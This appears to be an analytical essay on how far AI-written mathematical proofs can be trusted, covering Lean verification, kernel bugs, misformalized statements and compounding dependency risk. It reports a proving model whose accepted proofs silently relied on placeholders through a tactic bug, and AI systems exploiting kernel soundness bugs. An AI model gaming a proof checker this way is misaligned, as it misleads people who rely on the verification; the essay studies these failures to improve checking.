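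A track record can still be useful despite the objection. We trust a thermometer, which has no beliefs, because its past readings were accurate. But the objection does explain why readers should not treat a confident, professional style as evidence. Fluency is a useful sign of competence in human authors because those who write fluently about an advanced subject usually understand it, whereas a model can write a false step as fluently as a true one.

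*The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics* takes the stronger position that no degree of reliability would turn a model's output into mathematical justification. If this is right, even a system with a million correct theorems and no mistakes would give us only the kind of reason we have to trust a very good weather forecaster. This position conflicts with Paseau's view that people can know mathematical statements without proof.

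The two sides disagree less than it seems, because a defender of track records can grant that a record is a different kind of reason from a proof. A record gives every theorem from the same source the same support, and it does not show which assumption a theorem depends on or whether the argument would still work after a small change. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true may not need that information. In the essay *Proofs and Prompts*, a mathematician says he believes claims verified in Lean, but he calls this "basically an appeal to authority" and says he does not know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them himself.

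In *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, Duede and Davey (2024) ask whether AI systems can give us a priori knowledge, meaning knowledge whose justification does not rest on observation. They agree with the philosopher Tyler Burge that the 1976 computer proof of the four colour theorem gave its authors such knowledge, because the program only automated steps of reasoning that people already used. But nobody can see whether a neural network's internal workings amount to sound reasoning, so trust in its answers has to come from observing how often it has been right.

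Their solution is to attach a proof checker that automates the human practice of checking proofs. They argue that its users can then gain a priori knowledge of a theorem even if the network remains opaque and the proof is too long for anyone to read. The network's track record no longer matters, because a proof that passes is equally good however often the network is wrong. The track record still matters for readers of the October papers without Lean certificates, since they have no such checker to rely on.

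## What uncertainty is left when a computer has checked the proof?

If Lean has accepted a proof, readers can treat its formal statement as proved, even if the author is unreliable. But the statement may not mean what the reader thinks, the proof may use an added assumption, or the checker may have a bug.

### From statement to acceptance

DeDeo and Duede (2026), in *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof*, give part of a Lean proof that the primes never run out. It begins

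`theorem primes_unbounded (n : Nat) : ∃ p, Prime p ∧ p ≥ n`

which means that for every natural number n there is a prime p at least as large as n. A proof like this goes through five stages.

1. Definitions. Lean needs to know what "natural number", "prime" and "≥" mean. The definitions come from the author or from Mathlib, Lean's main shared library. Lean rejects a definition that is badly formed, but it cannot tell whether `Prime` means what mathematicians mean by "prime".
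2. Statement. Lean translates the first line into its core language. This rules out undefined symbols and leaves no doubt about what each variable ranges over.
3. Proof term. Running the tactics in the rest of the file produces a proof term, a complete record of the argument.
4. Kernel check. The kernel confirms that every step of the term follows the rules and that the term proves exactly the stated theorem. This rules out gaps. It also rules out citing a theorem that does not exist, as two submissions did in the June First Proof trial.
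5. Axioms. The command that lists a proof's axioms also covers those used by earlier lemmas. *LLM2Cert* (2026), a system that checks AI-written proofs, accepts only the three standard ones. They are the axiom of choice, a rule that equivalent statements are equal, and a rule for treating equivalent objects as one.

Anyone with the file can repeat the kernel check and print the axioms. Gusev and Bernal Neira conclude that people can therefore believe a proof from an AI system that nobody supervised, since they have to trust only the checker.

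### Placeholders and added axioms

People who write Lean proofs use the word `sorry` as a placeholder for a missing step. Lean accepts it as a proof of anything, through an axiom called `sorryAx`, and the file still compiles. *SorryDB* (2026), a collection of such unfinished steps, therefore does not count a successful build as evidence that a proof is complete. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) points out that a whole project can compile while its central theorem depends on a placeholder several lemmas back.

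Searching a proof's text for the word `sorry` does not catch every gap. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) tested three small proving models and listed the axioms used by every proof that compiled. With their search method, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B appeared to solve 44 of the 659 problems in PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems. Nineteen of those proofs depended on `sorryAx`, although none contained the word `sorry`. The model had used a tactic that looks for a suitable lemma and, because of a bug, could leave a placeholder without a warning.

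That is 43 percent, but it is not a general error rate. Vamshi and Yang found no such proof from the other two models, or from DeepSeek's model on three other benchmarks. They also used an old version of Lean, and *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports that Lean's developers have since fixed the bug. The result does show that a model rewarded for getting proofs accepted may exploit a flaw in the software that accepts them, though in this case one command was enough to expose it.

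The same command reveals other added assumptions. An author can declare any statement P an axiom and then "prove" P by citing it. A tactic called `native_decide` runs compiled code and accepts the answer. This adds an axiom and requires trusting Lean's whole compiler as well as the kernel. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that compiler bugs have led to proofs of False, Lean's name for a contradiction, from which every statement follows.

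### Bugs in the kernel

On 25 July 2026, a project appeared online with a purported disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1 always leads to 1. Lean's kernel and the independent checker nanoda both accepted the proof, according to a security notice from Openwall (2026). Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan traced the result to a kernel bug, and Lean's developers released a fix the same day.

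When the kernel simplified certain nested definitions of new types, it dropped any parameter that the definition never used, and so never checked what the author had put there. Leonardo de Moura, quoted in *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, describes this as a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's theory. Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the bug, because an earlier stage checks the same parameters. An attacker had to write a program that passed the definition straight to the kernel. The resulting proof of False used no axioms, as Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72844* records, so inspecting its list of axioms would not have revealed the problem.

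Nanoda did not have this bug. It had an unrelated one, which its author had only just fixed, and the Collatz file exploited both.

Two other flaws came to light that summer. Patrick Hulin, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, found a kernel bug that Lean's developers fixed on 22 July. The Collatz bug affected users of comparator, the tool the developers recommend for proofs that might be dishonest, but according to Lean's release notes, Hulin's bug did not. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a flaw outside the kernel, in a function that cuts up strings of text. The flaw made Lean display a nonsensical few-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as correct.

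Independent checkers are the main protection. Lean's June 2026 slides list four kernels, written in three programming languages, and a website where anyone can submit another. An honest mistake will pass two kernels only if it happens to trigger a bug in each, which is extremely unlikely when the bugs are unrelated. But an attacker can look for both bugs and combine them, so multiplying the kernels' small error rates can underestimate the risk. De Moura expects more such cases because "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels".

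After a kernel bug is fixed, anyone can recheck an old proof with the new version, and a proof that never relied on the bug will pass again. Six kernels have accepted the rewritten proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, so a kernel bug is now a much less plausible source of error for that proof than a mistaken definition would be for a less familiar theorem.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

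Suppose someone defines a prime as a number p greater than 1 that is not divisible by any number from 1 to p − 1, when the range should start at 2. Since 1 divides every number, no number is prime under this definition. Lean will then accept one-line proofs that every prime above 2 is odd and that every prime above 2 is even, because there are no primes to check. The kernel reports no error, and the axiom list shows nothing unusual.

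A computer-checked proof can still rely on a wrong definition. DeDeo and Duede report that an early formalization of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about pairs of primes, used a definition under which no primes existed. A simple test, such as trying to prove that 7 is prime, would have caught the error. People who write formal definitions now run many such tests, but passing them is only evidence that a definition is right.

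Some slips come from Lean's conventions. Functions in Lean must have a value for every input of the right type, so the library sets 1/0 and log 0 to 0, and 2 − 3 is 0 for natural numbers. *ProofVMM* (2026) gives the example of 12^(1/7) = 1, which Lean accepts because it treats 1/7 as whole-number division, which rounds down to 0.

Other errors in formal statements come from conditions that the author forgot. In January 2026, members of the Lean community examined a claimed formal solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow (*Zulip Chat Archive*, 2026). The definition of a solution did not require its domain to contain any points, so a "solution" defined nowhere would have qualified.

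Machine translation can introduce many such faults at once. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how AI agents translated a verified C compiler from another proof assistant into Lean. The first full audit found 1,091 propositions that the translation had reduced to "True", which is trivial to prove. It also found that the project's main file imported none of the translated modules, so a successful build that seemed to cover the whole project had compiled only that file.

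### How often statements are wrong

Error rates vary widely depending on how people and machines produced the statements. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a 2026 experiment with a swarm of AI agents in which 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed through a shortcut in a definition instead of a real proof. They also describe FormalMATH, a 2025 benchmark of problems that language models translated into Lean. Its automatic filters rejected most of the translations that Lean had accepted as well formed, and expert reviewers then removed more.

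Some errors still remained in the finished benchmark. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on its 5,560 problems and found 141 defects that a machine could certify, such as a counterexample to the statement or assumptions that contradict each other. These defects affect at most 2.5 percent of the problems, but the checks cannot detect a sensible statement that differs from the original. Across 13 versions of five benchmarks, the researchers found 398 such defects. This total counts some problems more than once, and half of it comes from one benchmark that stated its problems as axioms.

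An error in a statement can make it too hard to prove as well as too easy. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two models on 20 defective problems that were impossible to prove as written, and neither solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements, one model solved three and the other two.

Statements that a formalization error has made too easy will be overrepresented among those a machine has proved. Suppose, for illustration, that people formalize 1,000 open problems and get 50 wrong, making 25 trivial and 25 unprovable. An AI system proves all 25 trivial ones. If it also proves 3 percent of the 950 correct statements, which is GPT-6 Astra's success rate on the Erdős problems, that adds about 28 proofs. Nearly half of its checked proofs are then of incorrectly formalized statements, although only 5 percent of the statements were wrong. If it could prove 70 percent of the correct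 statements, the share would be under 4 percent.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe one such case, Erdős Problem 124. An AI system called Aristotle solved a formal version of the problem that was weaker than Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed the difference until the system found an easy proof.

Left to Solve, a public website that invites people to point their AI agents at open problems, is a large-scale example. It listed 45,232 problems in early December 2026, and press reports said 2,616 had been solved. Number 10's *SP-03* (2026), a blog post by Richard DeMillo, says that thousands of the machine-accepted submissions still needed a human decision and that reviewers had already classified many as addressing the wrong question. DeMillo, a long-standing critic of formal verification, doesn't say how many, so the post gives no error rate. But the reported solutions cover less than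 6 percent of the listed problems, and when so few problems are solved, faulty statements should make up a large share of the successes.

### When the formal proof differs from the written one

Even when the formal theorem is the right one, the Lean proof may differ from the proof in the accompanying paper. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a false argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The argument factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked the model to write this argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof with the correct factors. The check confirmed that the claim was true but did not test the argument the user had supplied.

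They found similar differences between the paper and the Lean proof for OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which concerns a fluid driven by an outside force. One step in the paper solves an equation for an unknown function and bounds its first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of the given function F. The closest Lean theorem uses m + 5. Both versions sum a series over frequencies, but the paper's terms shrink like the inverse third power of the frequency and Lean's like the inverse fourth. Both series converge in two dimensions. Lean's bound is weaker because it uses one more derivative of F, but F is smooth, so it has all the derivatives that either version needs.

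The other example is a bound on the effect of pressure. The paper's bound depends only on the size of the difference between two velocity fields. The bound in the Lean proof also depends on how steeply that difference varies, because the Lean proof uses different inequalities. Neither bound can easily replace the other.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes the dispute as one over whether the formal statement captures the informal one, but both of these examples concern steps inside the proof.

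DeDeo and Duede call the general difficulty the correspondence problem. A formal proof corresponds to an informal one if its theorem adequately represents the informal theorem and its steps track the informal reasoning. They illustrate tracking with a common but faulty version of Euclid's argument. Assume that N is the largest prime, multiply together all the numbers up to N, add 1, and conclude that the result is prime. With N = 5, the result is 121, which is 11 × 11. Lean's library contains a proof that there are infinitely many primes, but that proof does not repair the faulty version.

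Tracking is hard to judge in a long proof. The paper proving the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, a result about sets of numbers with few different sums, has about 13,000 words and 17 labelled results, while its Lean version has at least 910 declarations. AI-written proofs may be even harder to follow. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, measured 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects and found that 40 percent of the proofs would be shorter without their intermediate claims, compared with 13 percent in Mathlib. Many of those claims are unnecessary, so they are a poor guide to the main idea.

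DeDeo and Duede conclude that formalization cannot give deductive certainty about a particular written proof, because the evidence that the formal and written proofs correspond is always partly empirical. This seems right, but someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true needs only representation. Tracking matters to someone who wants to learn the argument or reuse part of it. For example, a mathematician who needs the m + 4 bound from OpenAI's paper cannot cite the Lean file for it.

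Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that the task is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. This limits methods meant to work for all possible texts, but a specialist can still compare one theorem with its formal version.

### Whether trusting Lean is an appeal to authority

In an essay for Proofs and Prompts, the mathematician Benjamin Friedman likens trust in Lean to an appeal to authority. Friedman bases this objection on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes's account of deduction as a dialogue between someone who wants to establish a claim and a sceptic who resists it. Lean automates the sceptic's role, but Friedman considers it a poor substitute for a human sceptic because mathematicians sharpen their own understanding by doubting a claim and trying to refute it.

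This argument is persuasive as an account of understanding. If it is also an objection to believing the theorem, it applies at least as much to theorems published in journals, whose readers rely on referees they cannot question. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, adds that mathematicians have long boasted of David Hilbert's formal standard of proof, but none of them followed it in print.

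The reliability of a proof checker is also unusually easy to test. Aryal, who does not work for OpenAI, could compile its projects and examine the proof terms without needing permission. Anyone who doubts the checker can use a different kernel or write one. A person (or another AI system) still has to read the statement, which is feasible because statements are usually far shorter than proofs.

OpenAI's October theorem states that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The paper has 199 pages, but the formal statement has nine lines and uses Mathlib's existing definition of the function, which Leech and colleagues think leaves "little room for rigging". But they also noted on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in the release matched the original problems.

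For this theorem, a reader can check that Mathlib's zeta function is the standard one without studying its definition. Mathlib contains proofs that the function equals 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … whenever the real part of s is above 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at s = 1. A standard theorem of complex analysis shows that these two properties determine the function everywhere except at s = 1. The zeta function is undefined at that point, but Mathlib assigns it a value of about −0.98 there by convention. Because this value is not zero, the convention does not affect the theorem.

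Few statements are this easy to confirm. A theorem about fluid flow needs definitions of velocity, pressure, force and solution, and any of them could contain a mistake like the empty domain. Reading these definitions takes much less work than reading the 230,000 lines of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, but the reader must know both Lean and fluid mechanics.

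## What happens when unchecked results are built on one another?

Most proofs use earlier results without proving them again. Small doubts about those results can add up to serious doubt about a theorem that uses many of them.

### How the risks add up

Suppose a proof has n dependencies, each correct with probability p, and errors in different dependencies are independent. Then all n are correct with probability pⁿ. If p is 0.99, that probability is about 61 percent for 50 dependencies and 37 percent for 100.

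| Chance that a given dependency is wrong | All correct, out of 10 | Out of 50 | Out of 100 | Out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 61% | 37% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 37% |
| 1 in a million | 99.999% | 99.995% | 99.99% | 99% |

A theorem can be true even if a result its proof relies on is false. So if the proof's own steps are right, the theorem's probability is at least the figure in the table.

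Randomized primality tests add almost nothing to the risk. Even using the worst-case error bound, a random 1,024-bit odd number that has passed forty rounds of Miller–Rabin is composite with probability at most 3 × 10⁻²². If a calculation relied on a million such numbers, the probability that at least one was composite would be at most 3 × 10⁻¹⁶.

That total comes from the union bound, under which the chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the separate chances, whether or not the failures are independent. The sum can be too high because it double-counts cases in which two dependencies fail together. If each of 100 dependencies has a risk below 0.01 percent, the total risk is below 1 percent.

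If a result depends on 50 others, each with a 1 percent risk of failing, the union bound says the risk that at least one fails is at most 50 percent. The actual risk is 50 percent if no two ever fail together, 39 percent if they fail independently, and 1 percent if they always fail together.

Correlation between errors lowers the risk for a proof that needs all of its dependencies, but it concentrates the damage when many proofs share a dependency. Suppose 100 theorems each use a lemma that has a 1 percent chance of being false. On average, one theorem loses its proof, whether the lemmas are separate or shared. If each theorem uses its own lemma and the errors are independent, the chance that ten or more theorems lose their proofs is under one in ten million. If they all use the same lemma, there is a 1 percent chance that all 100 lose their proofs at once.

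Every lemma checked in Lean depends on the same kernel. A library of a million checked lemmas therefore shares a single risk of a kernel bug, but such a bug could put any of them in doubt.

### A system whose papers are 99 percent correct

In *The Shape of Math To Come*, Kontorovich (2025) applies the same arithmetic to the steps of a proof. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete a chain of 1,000 independent steps correctly about 0.004 percent of the time.

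Kontorovich then imagines a far better system, which writes 100 research papers a day, 99 of them completely correct. A user would still have to read all 100 to find the faulty one, and might miss it if the error was subtle. The papers could be a good source of ideas and conjectures, but Kontorovich would not build on their theorems as established facts.

If each new paper used ten of the system's earlier papers, and each of those had used ten others, a paper would depend on 110 earlier ones. If each proof, including the new paper's own, had an independent 1 percent chance of containing an error, the chance that all 111 were correct would be 0.99¹¹¹, or about 33 percent.

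Kontorovich goes further and says that even 99.999 percent accuracy would not be enough, because in mathematics "a non-zero error rate creates an unusable tool". This is too strong, since published mathematics also contains errors, as Kontorovich grants, and internet encryption relies on primes whose tests could in principle have been wrong. At 99.999 percent accuracy, all 100 dependencies of a theorem would be correct with probability 99.9 percent.

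Confirming that the error rate is so low is harder. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one paper in 100,000 is wrong, specialists would have to check about 300,000 papers fully and find no errors. The imaginary system would take eight years to write that many. A randomized test has a proved error bound, so nobody has to measure its reliability this way.

Kontorovich would gladly use a system that wrote only ten papers a year, if each came with a formal proof and a formal statement that a mathematician could read and confirm.

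### One wrong sign and three withdrawn papers

According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), OpenAI withdrew the three manuscripts in October 2026 because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used.

All three manuscripts claimed to prove cases of the Hodge conjecture, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Roughly, the conjecture is that certain features of the shape of a space defined by polynomial equations come from smaller spaces of the same kind inside it. The first manuscript dealt with features called Weil classes on certain eight-dimensional spaces. *Rigidity, flexibility, and a sign error* (Lekili and Sheridan, 2026) explains how the argument failed.

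The manuscripts translated the problem into a different branch of geometry, where the argument required constructing a Lagrangian immersion, a shape that may pass through itself. Each self-crossing has a whole number called its degree, and the next part of the argument worked only if no crossing had degree 2.

OpenAI's manuscripts relied on a 2013 theorem of Tobias Ekholm, Yakov Eliashberg, Emmy Murphy and Ivan Smith to remove the unwanted crossings. The theorem has two cases, and the sign of a certain count of crossings determines which one applies. The 2013 paper used an unstated sign convention, the opposite of the standard one. The manuscripts used the standard convention and so applied the wrong case, which led to the false conclusion that every remaining crossing had odd degree. The method always leaves one crossing of degree 2, and Lekili and Sheridan show that this crossing typically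 makes the immersion useless for the purpose.

The 2013 theorem was correct, but the manuscripts misapplied it. So a count of a proof's dependencies should allow for both the risk that each cited result is false and the risk that the new proof misapplies it.

Nathan Humphrey was apparently the first to report the error to OpenAI. Several researchers were already sceptical, because the manuscripts used very general methods to obtain a delicate kind of object that such methods do not usually produce. This was a useful heuristic argument against the papers, but Lekili and Sheridan note that such intuitions can be wrong, and that the 2013 theorem had contradicted expectations.

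Not every paper on the subject in the release was affected. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of the release, lists another claimed case of the Hodge conjecture, for spaces called CM abelian varieties. The paper claiming this case does not cite the withdrawn one on eight-dimensional spaces, but it has no formal proof, so someone still needs to read it and check the argument.

### Why a search for proofs may find the errors first

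A false lemma can make any statement provable from the library that contains it. Suppose a library contains the lemma that every odd number which passes the Miller–Rabin test with base 2 is prime. The number 2,047 passes, so the lemma implies that 2,047 is prime. But 2,047 is 23 × 89, so the library now implies a contradiction, and in ordinary logic any statement follows from a contradiction. A program could derive both Goldbach's conjecture and its negation from this library in a few lines each.

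A mathematician who reached such a contradiction would look for the mistake, but a program that accepts any derivation of its goal would stop there. If the goal is false, every derivation must contain an error or use a false premise. If it is true but very hard to prove, a short derivation from a false lemma may be much easier to find than a correct proof. The pⁿ estimate would then be too high, because it assumes that a proof is no more likely to use a false lemma than a true one.

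The Hodge manuscripts fit this pattern, since the argument worked only because of the wrong sign. A mistake that hurt the argument would probably have made the attempt fail, and nobody would have seen it. Selecting the attempts that appear to succeed is therefore enough to favour errors that help, even if the system was not searching for a sign to misread.

This single case doesn't show how common the effect is. A related effect appeared in formal proofs, where a DeepSeek model found "proofs" that depended on a hidden placeholder. A direct test would be to add known false lemmas to a library and compare how often a system's proofs use them with how often they use similar true ones.

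### Hilbert's tenth problem over the rationals

One of the most prominent results in the October release depended on two others in the same release. Hilbert's tenth problem asks for an algorithm that decides whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no such algorithm exists. The same question for rational numbers (fractions) remained open until OpenAI released a 62-page proof that no algorithm exists for them either.

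One of the two supporting papers proves a "2-converse" theorem, which the main proof uses to find rational points on elliptic curves. The other proves a case of the Fontaine–Mazur conjecture, which the main proof uses to limit the size of certain numerators and denominators. If each of the three papers had an independent 90 percent chance of being correct, the whole argument would have a 73 percent chance of being correct.

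On 19 November, Pasten and Vidaux wrote in *On Hilbert's tenth problem for number fields* (2026) that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had yet verified OpenAI's solution. By then, the theorem no longer depended on that solution.

Bhargava and Burungale (2026), in *A Diophantine definition of ℤ in ℚ*, prove a stronger result without using either of the unverified papers. They show that there is a polynomial equation of degree at most four that has a rational solution whose first coordinate is q exactly when q is an integer. It follows that no algorithm can decide whether polynomial equations have rational solutions, because it could also decide whether they have integer solutions, which is impossible. They replace the 2-converse theorem with a 2017 criterion of Ye Tian, Xinyi Yuan and Shou-Wu Zhang, and the Fontaine–Mazur result with a 2023 theorem of Rafael von Känel and Arno Kret.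 Pasten and Vidaux considered it safe to assume that an earlier version, by Burungale alone, was complete.

Elliot Glazer and five others posted another proof, which started as an AI-generated draft. It had reached version 15 by 10 November, according to the references in *ℤ is diophantine over ℚ with 26 unknowns* (2026), and several researchers were still checking it later that month.

A second proof reduces the risk because the theorem is left unproved only if both proofs fail. If OpenAI's argument has a 27 percent chance of failing and a separate proof has a 10 percent chance, both fail with probability 2.7 percent, provided the failures are independent. They are not completely independent here, since Bhargava and Burungale took one of their comparisons between elliptic curves from OpenAI's paper.

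Other mathematicians began to build on the result before anyone had verified it. Sun (2026), in *38 unknowns for Hilbert's tenth problem over the rationals*, proves that no algorithm can decide whether an equation has a rational solution, even for equations with 38 unknowns. One step uses OpenAI's 2-converse theorem, which Sun says the paper does not reprove. But the statement of the main theorem omits this assumption, so someone who read only the abstract would not know about it. *On Hilbert's tenth problem over quadratic fields* (2026) likewise opens by saying that OpenAI proved the result for the rationals.

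Kozachinskiy, Pasten and Vidaux (2026), in *Why should ℤ be Diophantine in ℚ?*, took a more cautious approach. They set out to understand OpenAI's proof and replaced its hardest parts with three well-known conjectures. Their theorem is conditional and names all three conjectures as assumptions.

| Result | What it shows | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's October paper | no algorithm for rational solutions | two unverified papers |
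| Sun | the same, for 38 unknowns | one of those papers, on the 2-converse |
| Kozachinskiy and colleagues | an equation that picks out the whole numbers | three named conjectures |
| Bhargava and Burungale | an equation that picks out the whole numbers | earlier published theorems |
| Pasten and Vidaux | the same for quadratic number fields | the *abc* conjecture and the recent proofs for the rationals |

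### The fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

On 26 October, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a much more widely used assumption that other results in theoretical computer science rely on. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula made of three-part clauses can be true. Under the hypothesis, there is a constant c above zero such that no algorithm solves every 3-SAT formula with n variables in time 2^(cn).

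Computer scientists relied on the hypothesis because they cannot yet prove strong lower bounds outright. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) describes unconditional bounds for general computers as far beyond current techniques. Researchers therefore proved theorems that assume the hypothesis. A typical proof shows how to quickly translate any 3-SAT formula into a network that has a round trip through all its points exactly when the formula can be true. A very fast algorithm for finding such round trips would then solve 3-SAT faster than the hypothesis allows.

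According to *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026), hundreds if not thousands of lower bounds used the hypothesis in this way. They are all still true as conditional statements, but a theorem that begins "if the hypothesis holds" now gives no information about how hard its problem is. The translations still work, so researchers can reuse them with a weaker assumption.

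Brunner and colleagues propose going back to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt stated in 1990. It rules out running times of 2^(n^c) for any fixed c below 1, such as 2^(n^0.99). The new algorithms do not contradict it, because their exponent is proportional to n log log n/√(log n), which grows only slightly more slowly than n. With base-2 logarithms and no constant factor, the exponent is still about 0.97n for a million variables.

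Replacing one hypothesis with the other changes many of the old bounds only slightly. In this table, ε can be any positive number, however small.

| Problem | Exponents ruled out by the refuted hypothesis | Exponents ruled out by the 1990 hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT with n variables | any that grow more slowly than n | n^(1 − ε) |
| Round trips in a planar network of n points | any that grow more slowly than √n | n^(1/2 − ε) |
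| Guarding a terrain with n corners | any that grow more slowly than n^(1/3) | n^(1/3 − ε) |
| Colouring a network of treewidth k | any that grow more slowly than k log k | k^(1 − ε) |

The last row shows a real loss, because the 1990 hypothesis cannot be used to prove a logarithmic factor. (Treewidth measures how far a network is from being a tree.) Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* recovers the k log k bound for colouring from another standard assumption, with a mild extra condition on the algorithms it rules out. The assumption is roughly that no algorithm can efficiently find k mutually connected points in a large network when k is small. Molter also proves seven new bounds from it, six of which have the same growth rate as the old ones.

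The damage was limited because the assumption was explicit in the theorems. Anyone can find the affected papers by searching for the hypothesis, and can see exactly where each proof uses it. One well-known result, quoted in *waves hazards and guesses* (2016), includes the condition in its title: "Edit Distance Cannot Be Computed in Strongly Subquadratic Time (unless SETH is false)." SETH is a stronger form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so it was refuted too.

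Researchers had also treated such hypotheses as provisional. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026), which refutes another of them, says they "mark the current frontier of our algorithmic knowledge" and are not dogmas. Two more, the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses, were refuted within the same few weeks. A false theorem that later papers cite as established would be much harder to trace, since nothing distinguishes it from the other references.

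### Voevodsky's lemma

Building on unchecked results caused problems in mathematics long before AI. In a 2014 essay on why he had turned to proof assistants, Vladimir Voevodsky, a 2002 Fields medalist, described two examples from his own work.

One of Voevodsky's papers on motivic cohomology, a theory that connects algebra with topology, contained a wrong proof of a key lemma. Several groups had studied the paper in seminars and used it since 1993, but Voevodsky found the mistake himself while lecturing on the subject in 1999 and 2000. Although the lemma could not be saved as stated, he proved a weaker and more complicated version that was enough for all its applications.

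The other example ended worse, because the theorem itself was false. Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov published it around 1990, and in 1998 Carlos Simpson posted an argument that it could not be true. Voevodsky remained convinced of the theorem until 2013, when he realized that Simpson was right.

Voevodsky's explanation was that mathematicians hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if it comes from a trusted author and resembles arguments they know to be correct. AI systems now produce many technical arguments that resemble correct ones, although readers have less reason to trust these systems.

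### Are faulty proofs usually harmless?

Mathematics has survived errors like these. A common explanation is that most faulty proofs have true conclusions or can be repaired, which fits D'Alessandro's view that an acceptable proof may contain errors as long as experts can fix them. If this explanation is right, the pⁿ calculation overestimates the danger, because an earlier result with a faulty proof will usually still be true.

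Some evidence suggests that the same holds for AI-written proofs. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that OSVerify, an AI proof checker, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held after revision. Similarly, OpenAI revised 14 manuscripts in the October release and withdrew only three. The revisions repaired proofs, corrected statements, clarified assumptions and fixed one outdated citation, according to a Chinese news report, 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026).

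Independent proofs have also confirmed some of OpenAI's conclusions, including one on Hilbert's tenth problem. *Integral Hodge structures and atoms of fourfolds* (2026) confirms another, about which four-dimensional spaces defined by cubic equations have a simple description. Its authors tried to read OpenAI's proof, but gave up and proved the result directly with different tools.

But machine output may offer less protection. Mathematicians usually try to prove statements that examples or analogies have already made plausible. If such a statement is 90 percent likely to be true, it remains about 90 percent likely after someone finds that its proof is worthless. A system that tries to prove and disprove every open problem, and reports whichever attempt appears to work, may produce claims that are no more than 50 percent likely to be true once their proofs are found to be faulty.

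Repairs may also be less reliable when a machine makes them. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* gives the example of an AI-assisted manuscript on a conjecture in representation theory. OSVerify found a major error in the first draft, which GPT-6 Pro had written and another AI system had reviewed. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three further AI reviews found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof.

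A paper can fail even if the conclusion it builds on is true. The withdrawn manuscript on Weil classes may have claimed a true theorem, since nobody has shown that case of the Hodge conjecture to be false. The other two manuscripts still failed because they needed its construction, not just its conclusion.

### Using dependency graphs to decide what to check first

If specialists can check only a small part of what machines produce, they should start with the results whose failure would do the most damage. They can find these by drawing a graph in which an arrow runs from each result to every result that uses it. Suppose a lemma has a 2 percent chance of being wrong and 50 papers depend on it, while another paper has a 10 percent chance of being wrong but nothing depends on it. The expected number of papers affected by an error is about one for the lemma (51 × 0.02, counting its own paper)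 and 0.1 for the other paper. If both take equally long to check, the lemma should come first, even though it is less likely to be wrong.

Such graphs are fairly easy to extract from formal proofs, because the software has to look up the earlier results each proof uses. Researchers have already analysed the network of dependencies in Mathlib. For ordinary papers, somebody has to read the argument, because a bibliography shows only that one paper cites another. The citing paper's proof may use a single lemma from the cited paper or nothing at all.

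Park (2026), in *Dependency Graphs of Mathematical Arguments*, proposes that language models draft these graphs for human reviewers to correct. A graph would include unnumbered equations, constructions and claims made in passing as well as named theorems. A result's depth is the number of arrows in the longest chain of dependencies leading to it, and its bulk is the number of different arrows in all the chains leading to it. Bulk counts a shared part of the argument only once, as a calculation of risk should, because an error in a theorem used by three lemmas is one risk, not three.

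The graph also has to distinguish premises that a proof needs together from alternative proofs of the same result. A proof fails if any premise it needs is false, so each one adds risk. An alternative proof reduces the risk because it can still establish the result if the first proof fails.

Park would use a collection of reviewed graphs to suggest specific checks, such as whether a proof confirms the conditions of a theorem it cites. Such a check might have caught the sign error if it had included the convention behind the 2013 theorem. Park suggests testing the proposal by counting how many real errors reviewers find in a fixed amount of time, with and without the graphs, but reports no results.

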